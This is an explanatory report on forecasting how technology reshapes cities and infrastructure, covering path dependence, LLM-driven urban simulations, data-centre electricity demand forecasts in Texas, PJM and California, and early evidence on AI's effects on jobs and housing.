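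Path dependence can keep a city where it is long after the original reason for its location has gone. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied places where early American traders had to carry their goods overland, either past rapids or from one river to another. Tobacco growers upstream of the falls on the James River sent their crop down in small boats to the point that ocean-going ships could reach, and Richmond grew there. Augusta, Louisville and Chicago also began at such places.

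Canals and railways made these sites unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but Bleakley and Lin found that the towns did not shrink relative to either the average place or places that had once been equally dense. They should have shrunk if natural advantages alone decided where people live. In the Southeast, nearly every point where a river crosses the line of falls has a town or city of some size. The sites that had served the largest areas upstream are the most densely populated today.

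Bleakley and Lin think portage cities lasted because the early towns solved a coordination problem. People want to live where others live, many sites would do, and the existing town is the obvious choice. Bleakley and Lin found nothing inherited from the old towns, including transport links, that explained on its own why the cities lasted. Portage cities also have a smaller share of very old housing than other places, so inherited houses are an unlikely explanation.

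Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War soon returned to their earlier growth trends, so even enormous destruction didn't permanently change which cities were large. This seems to conflict with Bleakley and Lin's evidence from the American South and Midwest, but they suggest that Japan's geography varies more from place to place, which leaves fewer good alternative sites. Bombing also destroyed buildings without removing the expectation that people would return to the same city. Both findings indicate that big cities are hard to displace.

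*Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* (Allen and Donaldson, 2020) estimates a model of the whole United States on data from 1800 to 2000. In the model, small, temporary shocks change where people live, and the effects last for centuries. The effects are permanent, which is called path dependence, over much of the range of parameter values that fits the data, but they eventually fade over the rest, so the data don't settle how common path dependence is.

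A prediction that today's large cities will still be large in thirty years will usually be right, whatever technology arrives. Path dependence makes it hardest to forecast where new clusters will form and which small places a technology might make large. Counties that got electricity in the 1930s stayed larger than those that waited until the 1950s, so to predict which counties would grow, a forecaster in 1930 would have needed to know the order in which utilities would build their power plants. The direction of a technology's effect depends less on such accidents, because cheaper transport or power pushes development the same way wherever the first firm happens to settle.

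### Simulated people

In the newest city simulations, a language model chooses when each resident goes to work, shops or visits friends. Older simulations need rules for these choices, but a language model can respond to situations no rule covers, such as an employer that wants staff in the office only on Tuesdays.

The simulated residents often don't move around as real people do, even though their days sound realistic. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, 2026) compared two such simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim, with data on how people move around Greater Paris and Shanghai, including when they travel, the order in which they visit places and how much they differ from one another. It found a substantial gap between the simulations and the data. How varied the simulated residents were also depended on the default instructions, which suggests that researchers have to specify different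 types of people in advance.

Other researchers are building simulators to meet such tests from the start. *GTA* (2026), a traffic simulation, uses data on large numbers of real travellers, because earlier work had mostly judged whether simulated agents behaved believably. *CityBehavEx* (2026) matches real patterns of movement better than earlier simulators and can simulate 100,000 residents for 75 days in under an hour on a single graphics card. At that speed, a planner could simulate the same city many times to see how much the results vary.

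Planners are already using generative AI to draw future neighbourhoods and to work on flood prevention, according to a Northeastern Global News report on a review of more than 100 studies. The review, *Generative AI in urban science and practice* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the technology's usefulness depends less on its novelty than on honest evaluation and on checking it where people will use it.

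These tests cover daily trips over weeks or months. Researchers have not yet tested whether simulated residents would move house, change jobs or leave the region in realistic numbers after a new technology arrived. A test against past changes would be hard to trust, because a language model asked to play a family in 1950 has been trained on text saying that families with cars moved to the suburbs. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording a simulation's predictions before a change such as a new rail line or a city's first fleet of driverless taxis, then comparing them with where people live five or ten years later.

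## How well can planners forecast the infrastructure a technology will need?

Planners forecast electricity demand fairly well while it grows at a steady rate, and badly when the rate changes. American forecasts were much too high in the 1970s and around 2000, and too low in the early 2020s. Forecasts for AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are now wrong in both directions. Analysts underestimated how much companies had built by 2025, while utilities' lists of future projects include many that nobody will build.

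Electricity is a good test because load forecasts predict how much power will be needed by a given date, and utilities later measure actual demand. Utilities also have to commit money long before that demand exists. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, and the latest American nuclear expansion took nearly twenty.

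### The forecasts for 1980

In 1962 the Federal Power Commission, then the federal electricity regulator, estimated that the country's peak demand would reach 494 million kilowatts by 1980. In 1969 it raised this to 555 million, largely because of air conditioning, according to Financial History. The actual summer peak in 1980 was about 427 million. The 1962 forecast was 16% too high, and the 1969 forecast, though made seven years closer to the date, was 30% too high.

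The commission was right that air conditioning would spread, but it overestimated the growth of total electricity demand. Utilities were used to growth of about 7% a year, which doubles demand in ten years. In the 1970s national electricity sales grew a little over 4% a year, which multiplies demand by about 1.5 over a decade. A planner who extended the old rate for ten years would have forecast demand about 30% too high, the same as the commission's error.

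The main change was in price. Electricity had been getting cheaper after inflation for decades, and the old growth rate depended on that. After the 1973 oil embargo, electricity became more expensive, and customers used less than planners expected. Davis and Gertler's forecast for Mexico went wrong because it left out a price change in the opposite direction, a fall in the price of cooling.

Agreement between agencies did not guard against error. Cochran's *Electrical Energy Demand Forecasts* points out that the Atomic Energy Commission's 1968 and 1970 forecasts extended the Federal Power Commission's series, so they could not confirm it. A vaguer forecast did better. President Johnson's *Letter to the Chairman, Federal Power Commission* (1964) repeated a federal survey's expectation that electricity needs would double or triple by 1980, and generation grew by a factor of about 2.3. But the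 top of that range is 50% higher than the bottom, which leaves a utility with little idea how many plants to order.

The *1970 National Power Survey* described itself as a "general long-range guide rather than a directive or firm plan". Utilities had cancelled many projects by 1980, but that summer they still had about 31% more capacity than peak demand required, compared with the usual 15 to 20%.

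### Washington's reactors

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, made the best-known mistake of the period. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for twenty years, and forecasters expected serious shortages by the 1980s. The group began building five nuclear plants but finished only one. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, and some customers in the region still pay each month for the unfinished reactors.

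Choosing reactors made the error more expensive because they take longer to build. If planners expect 7% annual growth and get 4%, their forecast is 12% too high after four years, 33% after ten and 67% after eighteen. A gas plant takes roughly four years to build, a transmission line ten and a reactor eighteen.

Forecasts that are too low also do harm. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand above what planners had prepared for, and grid operators cut power to nearly half a million people over two days. *Electricity Planning*, a report by federal auditors at GAO, warns that utilities and their customers risk significant losses if new plants supply much more or much less power than people need.

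### The internet and the coal plants

In a 1999 report, the Greening Earth Society, funded by an association of coal-burning utilities, predicted that the internet could directly and indirectly use up to half the output of the American grid by 2010. The prediction built on an estimate that the internet already used about 8% of the country's electricity. *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu* (Ross, 2026) describes the report as influential.

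Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked that estimate item by item and found it about eight times too high. For example, it assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what a typical one used. In 2020, ten years after the forecast's target date, data centres used about 2% of American electricity (Koomey, 2026, *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*). All computing, including devices outside data centres, used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

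Power companies lost billions of dollars in the early 2000s after building for demand that never came, and many independent ones went bankrupt. Forecasts about the internet were only part of the cause. Deregulation had also just opened the market to independent generators, and investors rushed to build gas plants that could undercut coal and nuclear power.

Koomey warns that analysts have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades. That warning was sound until about 2020, but data centres' share of American electricity use then rose from about 2% to 4.4% in three years.

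### Too low, and too high

American electricity demand grew 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019 and 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026). The increase surprised planners who had learned to expect flat demand. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to Chicago, forecast in 2021 that its summer peak would grow 0.3% a year for a decade. In January 2026 it forecast 3.6% a year, according to Behr's *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (2026).

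Specialists who track individual data centres also forecast too little capacity. The research firm BloombergNEF found that the United States had more than 47 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast (Utility Dive, 2026). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The largest miss was in Texas, which had 8.9 gigawatts against a forecast of 7.4. The forecast was for the near future, and most of the buildings were already under construction.

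Some recent revisions have gone up and others down:

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre demand in the US in 2035 (BloombergNEF) | 78 GW, April 2025 | 106 GW, December 2025; 194 GW, July 2026 |
| Summer peak on PJM's grid in 2027 | 164 GW | 160 GW, January 2026 |
| Peak demand in Texas in 2032 | 368 GW, April 2026 | 175 GW, July 2026 |

BloombergNEF's forecast of data-centre power demand in 2035 rose about 2.5 times in 15 months (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded body, also raised its estimates. Its latest report, *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. That range is 60% higher than EPRI's earlier one, which must have been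 very roughly 6% to 11%, so most of the new range lies above the old one. The newest worldwide estimate, in BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (November 2026), is that data centres will use 2,354 terawatt-hours in 2035, which is 7% of the world's electricity and almost four times what they use now.

PJM cut its peak forecast by 4 gigawatts out of 164 because some of the data centres in the previous forecast had no firm contract for power and had not committed to construction. Small changes in this forecast can matter a great deal because PJM uses it to decide how much generating capacity to buy. Its last auction cost a record $16.4 billion and still fell 6 gigawatts short. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) quotes a forecasting executive who put the remaining shortage at 2 gigawatts,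 so a cut of about 2% in expected demand removed about two-thirds of the shortfall.

### Counting requests to connect

Forecasters use four main methods for data centres: extrapolation, counts of connection requests, counts of chips, and models of what the installed machines will use. Each fails in a different way; extrapolation, for example, fails when growth changes pace, as it did after 1973 and again after 2020.

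Utilities can easily count requests for power, since a company that wants it for a data centre has to apply for a connection. In April 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, filed a forecast, required by new state rules, that took these applications at face value. It projected a peak of 367,790 megawatts by 2032, more than four times the record at the time. In the announcement, ERCOT (2026) said it believed the figure was "higher than expected future load growth" and that it was not a prediction of what companies would build.

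*CEO Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, 2026), put forecast electricity demand for 2032 at 111 gigawatts without new large and medium-sized projects. Projects that utilities reported added another 256 gigawatts, 228 of them from data centres.

The forecast implied a peak of 112 gigawatts for the summer of 2026, which was only months away, although ERCOT's own comments to regulators on the forecast projected only 90.5 to 98, according to Utility Dive. Demand peaked at a record 91.3 gigawatts on July 22, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026). *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly averages kept breaking records into late August. Texas demand was growing fast, but the requests overstated it by about a fifth in the first summer.

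Requests overstate demand for several reasons:

- **Many are tentative.** Of about 446 gigawatts of large applications in ERCOT's April count, 321 had come without any of the required engineering studies.
- **Some are duplicates.** Developers "queue shop", applying to several utilities for one data centre and dropping the applications that move slowly or cost too much.
- **Projects run late and use less than they asked for.** ERCOT found that large sites due in 2022 to 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres reached only about half of the load they had requested, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty*. In July 2026, sites with approval to draw 9,456 megawatts peaked at 4,370, by ERCOT's count.
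- **The power may not exist.** The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030, as Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reports.

Discounting the requests can correct the national forecast but not the local ones. If a company applies to four utilities for one 500-megawatt data centre, and each counts the request in full, their forecasts together include 2,000 megawatts. Suppose each utility instead correctly gives the project a one-in-four chance and plans for 125 megawatts. The national total is then right, but once the company chooses a site, three utilities have planned for 125 megawatts too much and the fourth for 375 too little.

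Past experience also points to a much higher peak in Texas than ERCOT's revised forecast. If half of the requested 256 gigawatts arrived, about six months late, the 2032 peak would be about 235 gigawatts. By late July, Vegas was telling state senators to expect about 175, which implies that only a quarter of the requested load will appear. DiGangi's September article gave a third ERCOT figure, 154 gigawatts by 2035. By September, anyone planning a power station in Texas had three ERCOT forecasts to choose from, the highest more than double the lowest.

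### California's discounts

California publishes its discounts, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) starts with 23,278 megawatts of requests and applies two corrections. First, it assumes that a data centre's peak will be 67% of what it asked for. Then it multiplies by the chance that projects at each stage will go ahead:

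| Stage of the project | Requested | Chance, main forecast | Chance, local-grid forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 MW | 70% | 100% |
| Application | 9,587 MW | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 MW | 0% | 10% |

For applications, the main forecast is 9,587 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 2,120 megawatts. The totals by 2040 are 4,855 megawatts in the main forecast and 7,381 megawatts in the forecast for local lines, or 21% and 32% of the requests. Local planners use the higher forecast because a line that is too small can cut off a neighbourhood, while a region can share spare power plants.

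The commission makes an exception for Silicon Valley Power, the city utility of Santa Clara, and counts all its projects as certain to go ahead. Some projects there drop out, but others soon replace them. This is sensible in a place that has attracted data centres for decades, though it wouldn't work for a rural county with a single application.

The percentages come mainly from talks with utilities, not from a large record of past projects. The 67% is the upper end of what Silicon Valley Power has seen at existing sites, and AI data centres may run harder. The forecast levels off in the mid-2030s because it includes only the requests utilities already have, not because anyone expects growth to stop. In a single year the commission raised its main figure for 2040 by about 1,300 megawatts and its local figure by about 3,200.

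### Counting chips and machines

Forecasters can avoid duplicate requests by counting AI chips, because each chip can only go into one data centre. In 2026, BloombergNEF forecast 118 gigawatts of American data centre demand in 2030 by counting likely construction projects, and 160 gigawatts based on expected chip deliveries. The chip-based forecast could be too high because chips can go to other countries or wait in storage for a building with power, and manufacturers may deliver fewer than they plan.

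Models of what the machines will use go into more detail. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, produced at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiply expected shipments of each kind of equipment by the electricity it uses and add the cooling. Their main estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of American electricity. They then changed one assumption at a time:

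| Changed assumption | Use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| More AI chips | 664 TWh | +15 |
| Fewer installations of equipment | 578 TWh | −71 |
| AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner | 590 TWh | −59 |
| AI servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | +133 |

The estimate changed most with how heavily the servers are used, which the companies know but rarely publish. Combining all the uncertainties gave a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours.

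Small errors in forecasts of computing itself also compound quickly. Ross cites research that found AI chips became 40% more efficient each year between 2022 and 2024. If that trend continues and the amount of computing doubles every year, electricity use grows 43% a year and is six times as high after five years. If computing grows 80% a year instead, electricity use is 3.5 times as high.

Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they measure different things. BloombergNEF's 118 gigawatts and the laboratory's 649 terawatt-hours match if data centres use about 63% of their capacity on average. California's figures imply a similar share, 57 to 60%, because a site's peak use is about 67% of the capacity it requests and its average use is 85 to 90% of its peak. Other published estimates of capacity in 2030 do disagree, by about 100 gigawatts.

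Each of these methods also tracks only one of the things a data centre needs. Suppose the supplies of chips, power and building sites could each support either 80 or 120 gigawatts, with equal and independent chances. The expected figure for each is 100. But a data centre needs all three, so the country reaches 120 only if all three are high, which happens one time in eight, and the average outcome is 85. This is a reason to expect shortfalls even when each forecast is unbiased. According to RMI, JP Morgan found in May 2026 that more than 60% of the capacity companies had planned to finish in 2027 was not yet under construction.

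### When the neighbours object

Public opposition to data centres has grown along with the forecasts (Gearino, 2026, *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*). People object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that stalled or failed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers had abandoned projects worth less than a third of that total, and the rest were delayed.

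A developer may move a blocked project to another jurisdiction. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre called Project Blue into the city, and the developer then pursued the same site under county rules. Such opposition can make a local forecast completely wrong, though it changes a national one very little.

State governments can affect many data-centre projects at once. Georgia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, at least nine states have considered repealing similar incentives, and New York has considered a one-year halt to large projects. This is a serious problem for forecasts that give each project its own probability. Suppose a state has twenty projects of 500 megawatts, each with a 50% chance of being built. If their outcomes are independent, the total will usually be between 3 and 7 gigawatts. If a single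 vote in the legislature decides them all, the total will be either 0 or 10. The average is 5 gigawatts in both cases, but in the second, a planner who builds for 5 will end up with 5 too many or 5 too few.

High forecasts may also strengthen the opposition. When PJM expects more demand, it buys more capacity, and customers pay for it through their bills well before some of the data centres exist.

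### How much to build

A planner who has to decide now how much to build can base the decision on the range of possible demand and the relative costs of building too little and too much, without knowing what demand will be.

Suppose each gigawatt of shortfall costs $3 billion in blackouts, emergency power and lost business, and each gigawatt of unused capacity costs $1 billion. If p is the chance that demand will be high enough to use one more gigawatt, building it saves 3p billion dollars on average and wastes 1 − p billion. It is worth building if 3p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above 25%. The planner should therefore build up to the 75th percentile of forecast demand, the level that demand has a 25% chance of exceeding.

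If new demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12 gigawatts, the average costs are:

| Build | Average shortfall | Average surplus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GW, the middle | 1.0 GW | 1.0 GW | $4.0 billion |
| 10 GW, the 75th percentile | 0.25 GW | 2.25 GW | $3.0 billion |
| 12 GW, the most demand possible | 0 GW | 4.0 GW | $4.0 billion |

Building to the 75th percentile of forecast demand is the right plan, and building to the "most likely" forecast or for the worst case costs a third more. The right plan still leaves spare capacity three times out of four. Critics can point to that surplus even when the planner did everything correctly, so a surplus alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

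The 3-to-1 ratio is an assumption, and the true ratio differs between places. The EIA modelled a 2027 scenario in which demand in regions with many data centres grew 50% faster than in its main forecast and no extra plants were available. Wholesale prices rose 79% in Texas, which has few connections to other grids, and about 4% on average elsewhere. Texas therefore has more reason than its neighbours to build spare capacity. If a surplus cost three times as much as a shortfall, as it might with a half-built reactor, the planner should build only to the 25th percentile.

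The calculation also depends on the range being right. If demand could really be anywhere from 4 to 20 gigawatts, a planner who thought the maximum was 12 would build only 10. The average cost would be $10.5 billion, compared with $6 billion for building to the true 75th percentile. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 rose by more than 80% in seven months, so an error this large is quite possible.

Planners can also put off part of the decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests testing plans against a wide range of futures and building first what would be needed in most of them. Projects that can be built in stages, such as gas plants and batteries, then give planners time to see which data centres appear. Waiting works less well for transmission lines, because companies can build a data centre several years faster than a utility can build the line to it.

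### Making developers commit

Regulators have started to make developers bear more of the cost of a mistake, which also improves the forecasts. When companies risk nothing by applying, they have no reason to limit themselves to one application. In 2025, Ohio approved special terms for data centres served by AEP Ohio. Developers now have to show that they can pay, buy a non-refundable study, and pay a fee if they break the contract. Applications fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, compared with the utility's usual peak of about 10.5 gigawatts. RMI reports that these terms reduced AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 by about a third, and that similar terms reduced Indiana Michigan Power's by about half.

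The smaller forecasts are probably more realistic. In May 2026, for example, Georgia Power had more than 68 gigawatts of possible projects for 2032, about four times its record peak demand, and more than 60 of those gigawatts had no binding commitment. But some of the developers who left may have been serious and gone to a state with easier terms, and nobody can confirm that the smaller forecasts are more realistic until around 2030.

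Contracts can also include "take-or-pay" terms, which make customers pay for power they reserved but didn't use. If data centres cover half the cost of unused capacity, a surplus costs other customers $0.5 billion a gigawatt instead of $1 billion, and the planner should build to the 86th percentile. Agreements that let the grid operator switch off data centres in an emergency mean the planner should build less. If they halve the cost of a shortfall, the planner should build only to the 60th percentile. Texas passed a law that allows such cuts, and ERCOT has been building the control-room software to carry them out.

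PJM now counts a project due within three years only if it has a firm contract or a construction commitment, and discounts later projects that lack evidence such as control of a site. Pennsylvania has given its regulator access to utilities' contracts with large customers, partly so the regulator can find projects that more than one utility has counted.

Texas has made the biggest change. It received 225 new connection requests in 2025, under a system designed for 40 to 50, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. It will now study large projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two replacements for the 368-gigawatt forecast, one based on the share of earlier projects that had started drawing power on time and the other on the projects that passed the new checks.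 Regulators chose the second in June, as ERCOT had recommended. ERCOT expected a little over 100 of the roughly 450 gigawatts requested to qualify for the batch, either as settled projects or as ones to study further.

The new checks should remove many of the tentative projects, but they test only whether a project is ready, not how much power it will use. Sites that had passed every stage of the old process were drawing less than half of their approved load in July. Regulators could have combined the two methods by applying past results to the projects that qualified. The checks have also taken longer than planned. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data-centre projects before they went any further, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). In September ERCOT classified the projects only provisionally (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification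 issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026), and developers could still dispute the result.

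## How might advanced AI change where people live?

AI has helped push up rents in San Francisco, and employment is lagging among young Americans in office jobs that AI can do, but there is little sign yet that it has caused many people to move. Some forecasters expect AI to weaken big cities because people will need nearby colleagues less, while others expect it to concentrate money in a few of them. Both mechanisms are real, as were those that forecasters identified for the telephone, and which one proves stronger probably depends on how much of people's work AI ends up doing.

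### Learning without colleagues

People in big cities earn more partly because they learn from one another. Michael Goff, who reviews research on how cities change with size, argues that AI will weaken this advantage. The telephone and the internet connected people to someone who knew the answer, while AI can supply the answer itself. He cites a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI tool raised productivity by 14% on average and 34% for novices, but hardly at all for experienced agents. The researchers thought the tool had passed the experienced agents' methods on to beginners. If AI can do the same for lawyers, a beginner in a small town could learn what now takes years to learn in a city office.

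Goff also gives a size and a date, which few earlier forecasters did. Researchers often describe a city's output per person as proportional to N^β, where N is its population. He puts typical estimates of β between 0.05 and 0.10, and predicts that it will fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. If it starts at 0.08, the change looks like this:

| | β = 0.08 | β = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output per person in a city twice as large | 5.7% | 5.0% |
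| Extra output per person in a city ten times as large | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Output per person in a city of 5 million, if a city of 500,000 produces $70,000 | $84,200 | $82,200 |

(Goff also writes that wages typically rise 5 to 10% with each doubling of size, but his range for β implies 3.5 to 7.2%.)

Even if Goff is right, big cities would keep most of their advantage, and the change would be hard to detect. The United States has about 380 metropolitan areas. If output per person in each one drifts by about 10% over a decade for local reasons, such as an oil boom, chance alone would typically move β by about 0.005, half the change Goff predicts. He accepts that β could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and suggests checking whether the extra pay that young workers get in large cities is smaller in industries more exposed to AI. That would be a better test, but if those industries hire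 only the best beginners, average pay could rise and hide the effect.

Goff thinks AI would speed up a trend that has already begun. He cites research that adjusts for the kinds of people who move to cities and finds that the American urban wage premium fell from 16.2% in 1950 to about 5% in 2010. By contrast, Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh find in *Urban-Biased Growth* that wages have grown most in dense places since 1980, and that the link between wages and density has nearly doubled. Large business-services firms that use a lot of computing account for all of this change. The two findings could both be right, because the first compares cities with the countryside and the second compares denser places with less dense ones. But cheap computing is the closest precedent for AI in offices, and it favoured big cities.

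Goff also acknowledges a study that counts against his view. It examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs. Research may therefore stay in cities even if routine learning leaves them.

### San Francisco

AI companies have clustered in San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet of offices there over two years, according to *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (Hong, 2026). More than 40% of the country's open AI positions are in the city, according to a website that tracks technology jobs. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026).

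Housing costs have risen quickly. According to Hong, the average asking rent in the metropolitan area rose by more than $1,000 in a year, to $4,600 a month. Kaufman reports a 29% rise in the median price of a single-family house, though medians also rise when a larger share of the houses sold are expensive. Comparing neighbourhoods partly avoids this problem. Redfin's *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT* (2026) compares postcodes in five price bands. In the two years before ChatGPT's launch, prices rose by close to 20% in all five. In the two years after, they rose 13.4% in the most expensive band and 6.3% in the next, and fell in the cheapest. In New York, prices grew slowest in the most expensive band. Redfin, an estate agency, doesn't claim that this proves causation, but the pattern fits a boom in pay at a few local companies.

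Meanwhile, San Francisco was losing other office jobs. Employment in professional and business services there fell 10.3% between June 2022 and June 2026, the worst result among the ten metropolitan areas compared in the Economy League's *Philadelphia's Career Ladder Isn't Disappearing*. If the area had about half a million such jobs in 2022, it lost around 50,000, more than ten times the number of people Anthropic added worldwide. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which probably explains more of the loss than AI does.

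Clusters of AI firms don't necessarily increase an area's population. Where builders add few homes, arriving households with AI incomes mostly replace ones that leave. *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (Ludden, 2026) reports fears of this in a city where earlier technology booms had already driven many people out. If housing takes 30% of a renter's spending and the rent rises 28%, the renter is about 8% worse off unless their pay rises too. Hong interviewed a Meta engineer earning nearly $200,000 who shares an apartment in the next county because San Francisco is too expensive.

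### Three maps of exposure

The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, has produced three quite different maps of where AI and automation would be felt most:

- **January 2019.** Researchers extended trends in automation from 1980 to 2016 and expected most disruption in small, less educated communities. Kelleher (2019), in *A.I. Could Widen Economic Disparity Between Urban and Rural Areas*, reported it as a warning that coastal cities would pull further ahead.
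- **A later map of AI alone.** Brookings' *How AI will affect American cities* put manufacturing centres such as Detroit and Louisville among the most exposed, along with the farming and logistics hub of Bakersfield.
- **February 2025.** Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* put San Jose, San Francisco, New York and Washington near the top. In San Jose, 43% of workers could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas.

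*AI and American Dynamism* (Orrell, 2025) uses the first and last of these to show how quickly expert estimates go out of date. The estimates differ because the researchers were describing different technologies, not because they were careless. In 2019, few people expected AI to write reports before it could stack shelves.

The 2025 map shows smaller differences in AI exposure between places than its headlines suggest. Average exposure is 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones. Brookings calculated these figures by applying national ratings for each occupation to the local mix of jobs, so they measure AI's potential effects, not its effects so far. They also don't distinguish workers AI could help from workers it could replace.

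Forecasters have filled that gap with opposite assumptions. The 2019 forecast was that rural places would suffer because they were more exposed to automation. The OECD (2024), a group of mostly rich countries, also expected rural places to fall behind, but because they were less exposed to generative AI and would miss the gains. Exposure alone is therefore not enough to predict which way people will move.

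### Jobs, pay and adoption so far

Payroll records give the clearest evidence on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed young workers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. This matters for cities because people in their twenties move more than anyone else, and many go to big cities for a first office job.

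University graduates have also lost some of their pay advantage. The college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). If these figures are logarithms, as is usual, graduates earned about 87% more than other workers in 2022 and 78% more in 2026. Pay growth slowed most in occupations exposed to AI. Large, expensive cities depend heavily on graduates, so a lasting fall in the premium would weaken one of the main reasons to pay high rents there.

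Computers had a similar effect on clerical work. In "IT and Urban Polarization", Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro find that firms in expensive cities spent more on information technology per worker, and that routine office jobs such as bookkeeping disappeared faster there (summarised in the AEA's *IT investment and the earnings distribution*, 2026). A computer costs about the same anywhere, but a bookkeeper needs higher pay to live near New York. They estimate that cheaper computing explains about 30% of the relative decline of these jobs in expensive cities. Hedtrich expects AI to have especially strong effects in the same places.

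High rents may speed up automation only for a time. Suppose a clerk costs $80,000 in New York and $50,000 in Toledo, and software that does the job costs $60,000. Only the New York firm saves money by buying it. When the price falls to $10,000, both firms buy the software, and high rents no longer make a difference. If AI becomes very cheap very quickly, expensive cities may lose jobs only slightly earlier than everywhere else.

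AI use is spreading across the United States more evenly than AI companies are. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) measures use of the company's Claude models per working-age person. The top five states' share of this measure fell from 30% to 24% in six months, where perfect equality would give them about 10%. But Anthropic now expects states to reach equal use in 5 to 9 years, up from its earlier estimate of 2 to 5. The gap between countries widened slightly. The figures cover only Claude, whose users are more technical than most.

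Some other evidence is weaker than it looks:

- **Employment in American regions.** Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that areas that adopted more AI between 2010 and 2021 had larger falls in employment, mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services. Nearly all of that AI was a different technology from today's chatbots and agents.
- **Tokyo.** Kikuchi (2025), in *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, reports that AI made employment in Tokyo more concentrated by 4 to 5 percentage points, but the data cover only 23 wards and end in 2023.
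- **Cities and the countryside.** Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that AI raises wages where it is concentrated, in cities. The paper calls its panel of 120 regions an "illustrative calibration" and names no country, so it isn't evidence about any real place.

### Inside Beijing

The most detailed study of a single city found that jobs exposed to AI stayed in the centre while advertised pay fell. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Five language models rated how much of the work in each of 1,605 occupations AI could do, and the researchers used these ratings to score the exposure of 1,383 neighbourhoods. They then compared advertised pay before and after the release of ChatGPT in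 November 2022, using each neighbourhood's 2018 exposure so that later changes in hiring couldn't affect the comparison.

Pay fell by 13 to 14% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI, roughly the typical difference between one neighbourhood and the average. The most exposed jobs remained in the technology, finance and business districts, and those clusters strengthened. Employers there asked for more education while offering lower pay. He and colleagues suggest that AI made some skilled tasks easier and that too many graduates were competing for the rest.

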